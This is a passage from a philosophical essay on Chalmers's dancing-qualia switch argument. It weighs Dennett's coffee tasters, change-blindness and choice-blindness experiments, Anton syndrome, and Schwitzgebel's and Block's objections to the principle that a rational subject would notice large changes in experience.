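After an overnight inversion, you notice that the grass looks red because the surgery has altered how your brain functions. You hesitate, reach for the wrong paint, and say that the lawn is red. In the toy device, the report unit would receive a signal that differs from the stored one. Chalmers's switch is designed to prevent such functional differences. The overnight inversion therefore gives little support to the claim that a subject would notice a large change in colour experience that left the brain's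 functioning alone.

Dennett (1988) argues in *Quining Qualia* that even someone who wakes up to find that grass looks red can't tell what has happened. An evil neurosurgeon might have performed either of two operations overnight. One inverts an early channel such as the optic nerve, which supposedly inverts your qualia. The other leaves those pathways alone and inverts the links to memory that let you compare today's colours with yesterday's, which supposedly keeps your qualia the same but changes your reactions to them. Either way you wake up astonished, and you can't tell from your experience which operation you have had.

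The second operation makes a colour seem to have changed when it hasn't. On van Heuveln and colleagues' account of the switch, the colour does change, but memory makes it seem constant.

### The coffee tasters

Dennett develops the problem with a story about two coffee tasters, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, whose job at Maxwell House is to keep the coffee tasting the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they arrived but no longer like it. Chase says it tastes just as it did six years ago, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but the coffee no longer tastes to him as it did. Because the other tasters agree that the coffee is the same, he thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds or with whatever analyses their signals.

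Chase and Sanborn could each be wrong. The taste may have shifted so gradually that Chase never noticed, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering the old taste, much as people who revisit their first school are surprised at how small the desks are. For either man, both the taste and his standards may have changed a little.

If Chase can't recognize a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, we have little reason to trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. If tests found a fault in the nerves from Sanborn's tongue, that would support his version of events. But Dennett argues that such tests are limited, because qualia are supposed to affect what people do only through their judgments, and a judgment reflects both how the coffee tastes and how the person reacts to the taste. When each has changed only slightly, we can't tell from behaviour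 how much each change contributed.

Dennett then imagines that a surgeon has crossed Chase's taste connections, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. In time Chase calls sugar sweet again, stops wanting gravy on his ice cream, and passes every test as he did before the operation. Suppose physiologists trace his recovery to an adjustment in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Dennett says two explanations would still be possible. Sugar may still taste wrong to Chase, but his memories have changed to match, so he no longer notices. Or the comparison may happen before the taste reaches his experience, so that sugar tastes sweet again. Chase can't tell which is true, and Dennett thinks the physiology won't show which either, because it doesn't show at what stage of the process the qualia occur.

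The subject of the switching experiment is in a similar position. Either the apple has looked red throughout, or its look and the subject's memory of its look have changed together. A blind test of memory couldn't distinguish these cases, because the subject would do equally well in both. The subject's situation is stranger than Chase's in one respect, because the subject is comparing an apple with the same apple a moment ago, while Chase is comparing tastes across six years, or before and after a long recovery.

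Chalmers concludes from this sort of case that the look stayed the same, and van Heuveln and colleagues conclude that it may have changed without anyone experiencing the change. Dennett concludes that there are no qualia, by which he means properties of experience that are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible. If Chase needs laboratory tests to find out whether his own qualia have changed, he doesn't apprehend them directly, and his knowledge of them is no more intimate than his knowledge of the temperature of a room. Dennett accepts that conscious experience has properties, but he thinks the philosophers' idea of qualia is so confused that we should give it up, along with the question of whether Chase's qualia "really" changed.

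One can accept much of this without giving up qualia in the broad sense of what an experience is like. Chase's trouble is with comparisons over time. He might know directly how the coffee tastes now but know only fallibly whether it used to taste that way, just as he can see how tall a tree is today and be unsure how tall it was six years ago. Dennett expects someone to say "I know how it is with me right now", and asks what the point of this knowledge is if nothing follows from it about whether Chase or Sanborn is right. That is a serious difficulty for anyone who claims that the knowledge never goes beyond the present moment, but it is less serious if the knowledge can also extend to other experiences had at the same time, such as the taste of the biscuit Chase is eating with his coffee.

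Dennett's conclusion would be unwelcome to both sides in the dispute about the switch. If there is no fact about whether the apple's look changed beyond how the subject functions and judges, Chalmers's opponent can't describe a hidden change from red to blue, and Chalmers can't say that a property beyond the functioning stayed the same.

### A flip in the middle of a glance

Some comparisons may not need memory. The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in 1923 that we see the second hand of a clock moving, but only see that the hour hand *has moved*. We have to remember where the hour hand was to know that it moved, whereas the second hand's movement seems to be part of what we see. Following William James, philosophers use the term "specious present" for the short span within which we seem to be directly aware of change. Estimates of its length usually range from a fraction of a second to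 a few seconds.

The switch could instead happen within such a span. Whether that avoids the objection about memory depends on how we are aware of change.

On retentional theories, your experience at each moment includes a trace of what has just passed. When you hear the second note of a tune, you are still aware of the first as just past. The trace is part of your present experience, so your present brain state has to produce it. In Bob's case, the silicon circuit would presumably produce a just-past blue along with a present blue. The explanation is the same as for recollection, but over a shorter time, and van Heuveln and colleagues can give the same answer.

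On extensional theories, an experience of change takes time, just as the change does. When a lamp turns from red to blue, your experience of the change has an earlier red part and a later blue part. The brain doesn't need to rebuild the red, because the red is still part of the same experience. If these theories are right, the third argument for answering no also has a gap, because it only compares SiliBob's brain at one moment with how it would have been if silicon had been in use all along. If the experience lasts half a second, we have to compare the whole half-second. A half-second that starts with neurons in use and ends with silicon in use is physically different from one with silicon in use throughout, even though the brain ends up in the same state.

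This allows for Bob to experience the change but doesn't show that he does. For him to experience it, the red part and the blue part would have to belong to one experience, and van Heuveln and colleagues could say that they belong to two systems. That seems a weak reason for dividing the experience in two, since most of the brain keeps working through the flip.

A better reason for doubt comes from the waterfall illusion. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards without changing position. This is probably because some cells in the visual system respond to movement itself. If awareness of a change of colour works in a similar way, an experience of red followed by one of blue isn't enough to produce it, and the cells that respond to changes of colour don't respond to the switch. But an opponent of organizational invariance can't rely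 too heavily on this argument, because they deny that the functioning of cells determines what experience is like.

If Bob does experience the change, Chalmers's argument gets stronger, because Bob watches the apple turn blue and judges that nothing has happened. Even van Heuveln and colleagues consider this result untenable. An opponent might still say that the change was over before Bob could judge it, and that by then he remembered only a blue apple. But suppose the surgeon flips the switch a few times a second for a whole minute. A lamp that alternated between red and blue at that rate would visibly flicker, and you could see the flicker without remembering anything. If extensional theories are right and the flips bring an experience of change, the apple flickers in Bob's experience for the entire minute, yet whenever he asks himself whether it is flickering, he judges that it is a steady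 red.

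## Do people ever miss large changes in their own experience?

The noticing principle is a claim about rational, attentive people, so it should fit what psychologists have found about real people. Over the past fifty years, they have collected many cases in which people overlook things that seem impossible to miss. The experimenters change something in front of a person rather than giving them a silicon circuit, and this may or may not change the person's experience. A case would count directly against the principle only if a rational person's experience changed a great deal while they were attending to it and they still couldn't notice the change.

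### A stranger behind a door

Change blindness is the failure to see a change that is obvious once pointed out. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998), Simons and Levin produced it during a conversation. On the Cornell University campus, an experimenter with a map stopped a pedestrian to ask for directions. After 10 or 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them and blocked the pedestrian's view for about a second. Behind the door, the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers, who stayed and kept asking for directions. The two men wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 centimetres and had clearly different voices. When asked whether anything unusual had happened, most pedestrians said that the people carrying the door were rude. Only 7 of the 15 noticed that the experimenter had been replaced.

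The seven who noticed were all students about the same age as the experimenters. Simons and Levin suspected that people look more closely at members of their own social group, so they repeated the swap with both men dressed as construction workers and stopped only students. This time 4 of 12 mentioned the change. Three more said they had noticed nothing unusual, then claimed to have seen the swap when the experimenter asked about it directly. They couldn't describe how the men differed. One student who missed the change said she had just seen a construction worker and hadn't taken in the individual.

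There are three ways to explain a pedestrian who misses the swap:

- **Unnoticed change:** the pedestrian experienced one man's face and clothes in detail, then the other's, and didn't notice the difference.
- **Missing detail:** the pedestrian's experience never included much more than "a man with a map", so very little in it changed.
- **Forgetting:** the pedestrian noticed that the man looked different, but had forgotten by the time of the question.

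Forgetting seems unlikely, because the encounter took only a few minutes and one stranger turning into another is memorable. The student's remark suggests that she missed the details, although she might have seen them and not kept them in memory. Even if her experience changed, she had to compare the face in front of her with one she had seen before the door went past, whereas nothing interrupts the subject's view of the apple.

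In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people changes without a visual interruption. Viewers knew that something in each photograph would change and were trying to find it. Each photograph dissolved smoothly into an altered version over 12 seconds, and viewers then clicked where they thought the change was. They found 64 per cent of the changes in which an object faded in or out, but only 31 per cent of the colour changes. Other viewers did better on the colour changes, finding 41 per cent, when a blank screen hid the moment of change.

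Some of the 31 per cent were probably lucky guesses. People who saw only one picture from each pair, and guessed which object would change colour, were right 20 per cent of the time. If viewers who missed the change guessed equally well, the proportion d who really detected it satisfies

d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.31,

which gives a d of about 14 per cent.

These people were alert and were watching the picture for exactly the kind of change that took place. But the changed area averaged only about 2 per cent of the picture, and anyone who attended to it could see the change. Those who missed it were attending to the photograph but not to the part that changed, whereas the subject of the switching experiment is attending to the apple.

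The experiment helps Chalmers's opponent in another way. When the same colour changes happened instantly, viewers found 92 per cent of them. A sudden change normally sets off a signal in the visual system that draws attention to where it happened, and a slow one may not. Chalmers's switch is sudden, but it sets off no such signal. So our confidence that we'd notice an apple suddenly turning blue may come partly from a signal that the subject doesn't get. Chalmers can answer that someone already looking hard at the apple doesn't need a signal to draw their attention.

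### Colour at the edge of vision

A much larger part of the scene changed in the virtual-reality study by Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*. They put 160 people in headsets and let them look around filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, for 20 seconds each. Seven seconds into the fifth scene, colour began to drain from everything except the area the person was looking at. Eye-tracking cameras let the coloured area follow the person's gaze. After another 5 seconds the rest of the scene was completely grey, and it stayed grey for the last 8.

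The size of the coloured area differed across four groups of 40 people. One degree of visual angle is roughly the width of a fingernail at arm's length.

| Radius of the coloured area | People who noticed nothing |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

The smallest area covers less than 5 per cent of the visual field. The researchers counted people as having missed the change only if they answered "no" to increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the colours had looked different, and confirmed that they had missed it after seeing the effect again. On that second showing, they could all see the grey surroundings clearly and were astonished to have missed them. So the eye's limited colour vision away from the centre can't explain why they missed the change the first time.

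The three explanations of the missed swap apply here too:

| Explanation | Edge of vision at first | Edge of vision later | Thought at the time | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed change | colourful | grey | none | "no" |
| Missing detail | no definite colour | no definite colour | none | "no" |
| Forgetting | colourful | grey | "the colour has gone" | "no" |

Since the answer is always "no", we can't use it to decide which explanation is right. Asking sooner wouldn't help, because a question about the edge of vision makes people attend to it, which may change the experience we wanted to study.

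Cohen and colleagues accept that an experiment like theirs may be logically unable to separate these possibilities. They think forgetting is unlikely, since it would be surprising if people saw the colour disappear from over 95 per cent of the visual world and immediately forgot it. They conclude that we experience much less colour than we think.

That puts them on one side of a long dispute about how much we experience at once. On the rich view, we experience a wide and detailed scene but can attend to, remember and report only a little of it. On the sparse view, we experience only a little of the scene and are wrong to think that the detail extends to its edges.

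Both views are a problem for the idea that people know their own experience well. If the surroundings looked colourful and then grey, nearly a third of the people shown the smallest coloured area missed a change across most of what they could see. If the surroundings had no definite colour to begin with, those people missed no change in their experience, but they had presumably been wrong about it for years, since most of us would say that the world looks colourful to the edges of our vision.

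Both results are consistent with the noticing principle, which is about people who are paying attention. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked 20 people to watch for the loss of colour, and on average they could detect it when the coloured area had a radius of less than about 37.5 degrees. Paying attention helped them a great deal, though they still missed some changes.

In a small follow-up, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory supplies some of the colour that people think they see. Twelve people studied scenes in virtual reality. Before turning their heads towards a scene that was grey outside a central circle, six of them saw a neighbouring part of it and the other six saw a plain grey image. Two of the first six noticed the missing colour, and none of the others did.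 Zivsak and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the evidence is weak. If two of the twelve were going to notice whatever they had seen beforehand, there would be a 23 per cent chance that both were in the first group.

### What people can tell about things they missed

Psychologists distinguish change blindness from inattentional blindness, which means missing something in plain view because your attention is elsewhere. In the best-known example, people count basketball passes in a film, and about half fail to report a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the game. Many researchers have concluded that these people don't see the gorilla at all.

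*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on more than 25,000 people. In one, a cross appeared for a fifth of a second and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared off to one side. Afterwards, 28.6 per cent said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. The researchers then told participants there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing unusual, 63.6 per cent chose the correct side, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

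This could mean that some of them had seen the line clearly enough to place it and the rest were guessing. If the proportion who had seen it was k, then

k + ½(1 − k) = 0.636,

so k is about 27 per cent. Or most of them might have had a faint impression that helped only a little. The result is about the group, and doesn't tell us which individuals saw what. A larger experiment found that even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

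Why would anyone who had seen something say "no"? They might be unsure of it, or worry that admitting it would suggest they hadn't been concentrating on the task. To measure this caution, Nartker and colleagues also questioned people who had been shown nothing extra. They used two standard formulas, in which H is the proportion who say "yes" when the object is there, F is the proportion who say "yes" when it isn't, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve:

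d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

d′ measures how well people can tell whether the object was there, and c measures how reluctant they are to say it was. A c of zero means that they lean neither way. In an experiment where a coloured shape crossed the screen for 5 seconds, H was 0.71 and F was 0.073. These convert to z-scores of about 0.55 and −1.45, so d′ is 2.0 and c is 0.45. People were good at detecting the shape but leaned towards answering "no".

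A "no" is therefore poor evidence that someone experienced nothing. But the correct guesses don't prove that they experienced something, because information can affect what people do without reaching consciousness. Thornton and Fernandez-Duque (2002), in *Converging evidence for the detection of change without awareness*, explored whether the visual system registers changes that people aren't aware of. Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri examined such claims against strict criteria. Either faint experience or unconscious processing could produce a score of 63.6 per cent.

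The subject of the switching experiment can't do better than chance at guessing which circuit is in use. A red line that people overlook still has some effect on what they can do, but the switch has no effect on what the subject can do.

### Giving reasons for someone else's face

People can also fail to notice when they are given something they didn't choose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of each person's 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

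People spotted only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the total was at most 26 per cent. People were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked quite different. Many went on to explain a choice they hadn't made, and some praised a feature that appeared only in the photograph they were holding. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had picked, such as mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

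Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness". Members of the same group later tested for it with tastes and smells, and people caught no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the taste changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit, no more than half of them noticed.

Missing detail is a less natural explanation here than for the pedestrians, because these people had looked at the faces to compare them, some for as long as they liked. They may still have kept little more than a general impression. They were right about how the face in their hand looked but wrong about the past, as Bob is on van Heuveln and colleagues' account of the switch. Unlike Bob, whose brain contains nothing that could correct him, some of them still remembered enough of the first face to describe it.

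### Is a missed switch really so absurd?

In 2010 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that Chalmers overestimates how well people know their own experience. His case against the argument about gradual replacement starts from the dispute between the rich and sparse views of experience. When asked how much they are experiencing, some people will describe a wide, precisely detailed scene, along with background sounds and the feeling of their shoes. Others will say that they experience only one or a few things at a time, and don't feel their feet until they think about them.

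Schwitzgebel thinks these people aren't just using words differently and don't have radically different experiences. If he is right, sane people on at least one side are badly wrong about their own experience. That would make it less absurd to suppose that someone with a half-silicon brain could have dull, blurred experiences and call them vivid.

He also suggests how such a mistake could arise. Thinking about your feet may produce a feeling that you then assume was there all along, just as a child who keeps opening the fridge to check the light will conclude that it is always on.

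A defender of Chalmers could reply that people's experiences do differ, or that people disagree about what to call an experience. But even if Schwitzgebel is right about the dispute, the fridge-light mistake is about things we aren't attending to, and it arises because checking on an experience can alter it. The subject is already staring at the apple, so this mistake doesn't explain how they could miss the apple turning blue.

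Schwitzgebel uses change blindness to argue that a subject could miss the switch. He concedes that ordinary cases may be less severe than a missed switch, and that in many of them the person's attention is elsewhere. But he points out that the pedestrians were talking to the man who changed. He also thinks the switch is set up to defeat introspection, since the part of the brain that introspects could receive the same signals as before.

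A reader replied in the discussion of his post that people who miss a change in these experiments could have noticed it, and the experiments support this. Cohen's participants all saw the grey surroundings when somebody pointed them out, and Simons and colleagues' viewers could see a colour changing if they attended to the right place. But the subject of the switching experiment could know exactly what the surgeon is doing, look only at the apple, and try again a thousand times, and still never notice the switch. The reader found it absurd that a change in experience could be impossible to notice, but agreed that it isn't a contradiction.

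Schwitzgebel answered that he didn't see why such changes should be implausible. He compared the switch to the sceptic's story of a brain in a vat, which can't tell that anything is wrong because it gets all the same signals it would get from a real world. Our senses are normally a good guide to our surroundings, but nobody expects them to work in that case.

Ordinary change blindness is compatible with the noticing principle, which says only that an attentive person *can* notice a large change in experience. But Chalmers shouldn't treat this as strong evidence for the principle. Experimenters know what Cohen's participants missed because they controlled the display and could show it again. Nobody could confirm a change in experience that way if it were impossible to notice, so we shouldn't expect psychologists to have found an example even if such changes happen.

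### Blind people who say they can see

Some people are very wrong about their own experience even when they think about it carefully. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist, and apparently believe, that they can see. They make up explanations when they have trouble using their eyes. *David Chalmers's Dancing Qualia Argument* (2009), a blog post, uses this condition, which it calls "blindness denial", to argue that it isn't absurd for someone to miss a switch. It describes a similar, imaginary condition in which someone has no visual experience but has all the beliefs and feelings that normally go with it. A switch could then turn the person's visual experience on and off without affecting anything else in their mind.

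Chalmers considers blindness denial as an objection to his argument about gradual replacement. He replies that people who deny their blindness aren't fully rational. When the processes that form someone's beliefs are damaged, "anything goes", and the person might equally believe that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. The people in his thought experiments talk sensibly, draw reasonable conclusions and don't make things up. He claims only that a rational person whose mind is working properly can't be so badly mistaken about their own experience.

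This reply would be empty if the mistake itself were the only sign of irrationality, because then no missed change could count against the noticing principle. But patients with Anton syndrome also show their impairment by failing at things sighted people can do and by explaining away the evidence. The subject of the switching experiment picks out the red apple every time and has nothing to explain away. The blog post accepts that its imaginary patient wouldn't need to make up explanations, but suggests that the silicon circuit might count as a kind of brain damage. This raises the question of whether working in the same way guarantees being healthy.

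A commenter on the post gives a different reply, arguing that people with blindsight have it all the time, and that it would be much stranger if they kept moving in and out of it without noticing. This argument is less convincing for Anton syndrome. A patient who used to see has gone blind without realising it, which is about as large a change as vision allows, although it happens only once.

We also can't be certain what these patients experience. Chalmers says only that they likely have no visual experiences. A blind patient who vividly imagines the room might have a visual experience and be wrong only about its source.

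### Changes outside attention

Chalmers admits that his argument leaves a loophole, since silicon might still invert colours at the unattended edges of vision.

The virtual-reality study makes this loophole seem less far-fetched than it did in 1995, since many people fail to notice a loss of colour at the edge of vision. But the loophole depends on the rich view. The sparse view implies that we have no definite experience of colour outside attention, so there would be none to invert.

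Even on the rich view, if an inversion disappeared under attention, experience would depend on functional organization at the centre of attention and on something else at the edges, which Chalmers finds deeply unsatisfying. In the virtual-reality study, a computer tracked people's eyes and restored the colour wherever they looked. For Chalmers's subject, a law of nature would have to undo the inversion. Cohen's participants could see the grey at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it, once they knew to attend to it, so the law would have to follow every shift of attention, even when the eyes stayed still.

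## Why think that a rational subject would notice?

Chalmers's noticing principle is that "when one's experiences change significantly, one can notice the change". He applies it to anyone who is rational and paying attention, whatever their brain is made of. If the apple in front of you turned blue, you would notice because different light would reach your eyes and your brain would respond to it. Chalmers needs it to be true that you could also notice a change in your experience caused only by the surgeon's switch.

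Some philosophers would say the principle needs no evidence, because awareness comes with experience. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, separates two components of consciousness. A person looking at a ripe strawberry has a reddish experience, and she is also aware of that experience and knows it is reddish, not greenish. Shabasson quotes Joseph Levine's remark that qualia are "such as to necessitate awareness of them".

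Even if Levine is right, Chalmers needs more, because after the flip the subject could be aware of a bluish experience without being aware that it differs from the one before. As Mogensen emphasizes, Chalmers treats people's access to their own experience as an empirical regularity that we have learned from observing other people and from our own lives, not as a necessary connection of this sort. So it is fair to ask how good the evidence is.

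### What familiar cases can support

Chalmers says that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. He considers falling asleep, when your experience becomes dimmer but you don't believe that you are wide awake and having intense experiences. He also considers dogs, whose experience of colour is poorer than ours and whose eyes and brains are worse at telling colours apart. In both cases, functioning differs along with experience.

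Chalmers uses these examples to show how unusual the surgeon's operations are, but they also reveal a weakness in his evidence. Whenever we have good reason to think that someone noticed a change in experience, such as when a lamp turned from red to blue, an aspirin relieved a headache, or they put on sunglasses, their brain was also working differently. As far as we know, experience has never changed without such a difference in the brain, so we can't tell from these cases whether anyone would notice if it did.

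Vacchablogga worries, more basically, that we have little evidence that people judge their experiences accurately even in ordinary cases. Suppose Dave says he is having a red experience. Our main evidence for whether he is right is his own report. If we count his judgment as correct because he made it, he will seem perfectly accurate however unreliable he is. The same problem arises in your own case, because to check your judgment that you are experiencing red, you attend to the experience again and make another judgment of the same kind.

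There are a few ways to test people's judgments indirectly, but Vacchablogga doesn't think they get us very far:

- Someone who says that they saw only red at noon, and a minute later says that they saw only blue at noon, must have been wrong at least once. If a person never contradicts themselves like this, that is weak evidence that they are reliable.
- Someone who winces and screams but claims to feel nothing unpleasant is probably wrong. If people's behaviour usually fits what they say, that counts in their favour. But we then have to assume that we know which behaviour goes with which experience, and trust this assumption over the word of the person having the experience.
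- Someone who is good at judging questions in mathematics, chemistry and history may also be good at judging their own experience, though this is very indirect evidence.

The subject of the switching experiment would pass all these tests equally well whether or not the apple looked different to them after each flip. They don't contradict themselves, they reach for the red paint when they say the apple is red, and they are as good at chemistry as before the operation.

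Vacchablogga is probably too pessimistic about ordinary people. Almost everyone who stares at a green square and then looks at a white wall will see a pinkish patch. People give similar reports about many such effects, often without knowing what to expect. The simplest explanation is that they have similar experiences and can describe them. We accept explanations of this kind elsewhere, though this isn't proof.

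Let us suppose, then, that people are good judges of their experience. Chalmers still needs to get from people to all rational beings. Vacchablogga compares two principles:

- **General principle:** a rational being with no functional fault cannot be systematically out of touch with its experiences.
- **Restricted principle:** a rational being with no functional fault cannot be systematically out of touch with its experiences if it consists, and always has consisted, of the sort of material that humans consist of.

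Vacchablogga states these principles for the gradual replacement of neurons, but says that the same points apply to the switch. We only have to replace "systematically out of touch" with "unable to notice a significant change in its experiences".

Everybody we have ever observed has had a brain of the ordinary material, so our observations fit both principles. We can express this with Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change our confidence in competing hypotheses. Let G be the hypothesis that the general principle is true, and R the hypothesis that only the restricted one is. For any evidence E,

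P(G | E) / P(R | E) = [P(G) / P(R)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | R)].

If E is a record of how ordinary people judge their experiences, G and R make it equally probable, so the last fraction is 1 and E doesn't change the odds. Another million accurate subjects wouldn't help Chalmers here, since R also predicts that they will be accurate.

### Does simplicity favour the general principle?

If the observations don't favor either principle, Chalmers might appeal to P(G) / P(R), the odds we start with. The general principle is simpler, because it has no clause about material. We usually prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and the restriction may look like something an opponent has added just to escape the argument.

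Vacchablogga agrees that simplicity arguably favours the general noticing principle. But then Chalmers doesn't need the switch. Laws that connect experience with functional organization alone are simpler than laws that also mention what the parts are made of, so simplicity supports organizational invariance directly, without the noticing principle.

A defender could answer that the story of the switch reveals an unwelcome consequence that is easy to miss. Somebody who thinks that material matters may not have realized that they are committed to changes in experience that no one can notice. This is close to how Chalmers presents his thought experiments. He compares them with Schrödinger's cat, which makes clear what each interpretation of quantum mechanics implies without proving that any one of them is right.

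It isn't obvious, though, that this makes the opponent's theory more complicated. Suppose the opponent believes in a law by which neurons give red and silicon gives blue, and agrees with Chalmers that judgments of change depend on functioning. Then the subject will miss the change. This may be surprising, and it may make the theory less attractive, but the opponent doesn't need an extra law to explain it, so the theory is no more complicated than before.

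Restricting a claim to one material isn't always arbitrary either. Pure water freezes at 0 °C at ordinary pressure. The claim that all clear, drinkable liquids freeze at 0 °C covers more cases and doesn't mention chemistry, but gin is a counterexample. People who had never come across any clear liquid except water would have no observations against the broader claim, but they would still be wrong to rely on it, because freezing points depend on what a liquid consists of. Chalmers and his opponents disagree about whether experience similarly depends on what a system is made of.

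So simplicity gives some support to Chalmers's conclusion, but most of that support doesn't come from the switch. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, accepts that treating a person, a silicon robot and everything between them alike would be more elegant. But Chalmers wants to persuade people who suspect that nature is inelegant in just this respect, so simplicity will carry little weight with them.

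### A subject with nothing wrong with them

Besides observation, Chalmers could appeal to what we know about why people make mistakes. They are tired or confused, or part of their brain isn't working properly. None of this is true of his subjects. In the companion argument about gradual replacement, he imagines Joe, who has silicon in place of many of his neurons and describes his dull experiences as vivid. Joe's mind works as well as Chalmers's, since the two are functional isomorphs. Chalmers concludes that Joe has no "functional pathology", and he would say the same about the subject of the switching experiment.

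Block disputes this in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). According to Mogensen, Block argues that on a natural reading Joe does have a pathology, because the processes he uses to introspect are completely misfiring. Chalmers can answer that these processes work just as they do in a healthy person. But that answer assumes that a mind's health depends only on its fine-grained functional organization, which Block says begs the question. Schwitzgebel agrees with Block and quotes his remark that Joe's pathology is one of the conditions that make introspection unreliable.

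A compass next to a steel beam doesn't point north, though its needle turns freely and responds to the magnetic field exactly as it should. A repair shop would find nothing to fix. You could reasonably say that nothing is wrong with the compass, or that it isn't working in that spot. When Chalmers says that Joe's mind is working well, he is judging it as one would judge the needle, by how it responds, whereas Block is thinking of the compass's job, which is to point north.

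Block is right that Chalmers can't settle the matter with a definition. But Block can't treat the missed change as the only sign of pathology either, because that would make the noticing principle empty. It would be fairer to judge the subject's health by other signs, such as whether they reason well, remember what they were told and change their mind when they should. By those standards the subject is rational.

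One problem for Chalmers is that rational people can still be wrong. A brain in a vat is wrong about nearly everything around it, but as Vacchablogga points out, moving your brain into a vat overnight wouldn't make you any less rational. So a rational being with no functional fault can be out of touch with reality in general. If it can't be out of touch with its own experience, experience must be special in some way.

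Experience would be special if functional organization determined it. Your surroundings can change while your brain goes on working in the same way, but on this view your experience can't. However, this is what Chalmers is trying to prove. Vacchablogga doesn't make too much of the circularity, since any valid argument starts to look question-begging if you examine it for long enough. Vacchablogga's point is only that the noticing principle doesn't follow from a more general and obvious truth about rational people.

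Mogensen also thinks that Chalmers should explain his assumptions about introspection more clearly and support them better. But he finds Joe's case bizarre enough that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

### An introspection module with unchanged input

Even if rational people can be wrong about their experience, an opponent should be able to explain how the subject of the experiment goes wrong. Schwitzgebel offers a simple explanation, supposing for the sake of argument that introspection takes place in an Introspection Module in the pineal gland, a small structure deep in the brain. When you ask yourself whether you are experiencing red, the module sends a query to the occipital lobe, which processes vision at the back of the brain. The occipital lobe sends back a signal, and the module makes a judgment.

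Suppose the surgeon now replaces the part of the occipital lobe responsible for the red experience with a silicon circuit that has the same outputs, including the same replies to the module. If the new circuit produces a different experience, it will still send the reply that normally means red. The module has no other source of information, so it judges that the experience is red. Every part of the system does what it did before, but the subject is mistaken because the usual connection between the reply and the experience no longer holds.

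Schwitzgebel doesn't believe that introspection is this simple, but the explanation doesn't depend on there being a single module or on where it is in the brain. The swapped circuit affects whatever processes lead to the subject's judgment just as the original would have.

He compares the subject to someone looking at a tree. In good light, you can reliably tell whether a tree 50 feet away is green. But suppose someone replaces it with a red tree and puts a device in front of it that turns its red light green. You will, unsurprisingly, say the tree is green, because your eyes receive the same light they would have received from a green tree.

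A defender of Chalmers can object that the cases differ. You are wrong about the tree but right about how it looks to you, whereas the subject of the switching experiment is supposed to be wrong about how something looks, or at least about whether its look has changed. There is no device between a person and how an apple looks to them. Shoemaker, who denied that introspection is a kind of looking, would reject the comparison for this reason.

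The comparison does exaggerate the distance between people and their experiences. But Schwitzgebel's explanation needs only the much weaker assumption that having an experience and judging whether it has changed are separate events in the brain. This is hard to deny, since you can look at an apple for a minute without asking yourself whether its colour has changed, and when you do ask, your brain has to do something more. If that further process gets the same input as before, it will give the same answer.

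Chalmers might prefer a theory that connects experience and introspection more closely. Schwitzgebel considers one on which you necessarily experience whatever the module represents, such as red. Swapping the occipital lobe would then not change the colour you experience, so the surgeon would have to swap the module itself to change it. Suppose a silicon module somehow gives a different experience. It still represents the experience in a functionally identical way and sends the same messages to the rest of the brain. Schwitzgebel thinks the subject would lack the concepts or memory needed to notice the difference.

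To make this seem less strange, Schwitzgebel points out that you might see one shade of maroon, blink, and then see a very slightly different shade without noticing, because your concepts and memory of colours aren't precise enough. This is a weak comparison, because the subject has perfectly good concepts of red and blue. Schwitzgebel accepts that the difference is much larger and that precision isn't the problem, but he thinks the explanation is fundamentally similar. A better explanation seems to be that the subject has the right concepts, but nothing in the brain prompts the subject to apply them differently.

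Mogensen's discussion of gradual replacement suggests another explanation. If you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you will probably attend to the blue of the sky instead. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. Mogensen assumes a weak version, on which it is at least rare or difficult to attend to any feature of an experience other than what it represents. Mogensen says that Joe's failure to notice would "hardly be baffling" if his experience differs from a normal person's only in some such feature.

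Whether transparency could explain a failure to notice depends on what changes at the flip. Perhaps the "blue" experience still represents the apple as red, since red things cause it and it leads the subject to treat the apple as red. The subject could then notice the change only by attending to the quality of the experience apart from the colour it represents, and people may be bad at that. But if the experience now represents the apple as blue, transparency wouldn't explain the failure, because the difference would be in the colour the apple appears to have.

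### Should we trust a half-silicon subject more than a robot?

Schwitzgebel's main argument in 2024 doesn't require a theory of introspection. He reasons that Chalmers must be trying to convince people who aren't sure whether a silicon isomorph would be conscious. Such an isomorph, which Chalmers calls Robot, will say that it is having vivid experiences. Anyone who trusted this report would already believe that Robot is conscious and wouldn't need Chalmers's argument. So the people Chalmers is addressing don't trust Robot's reports.

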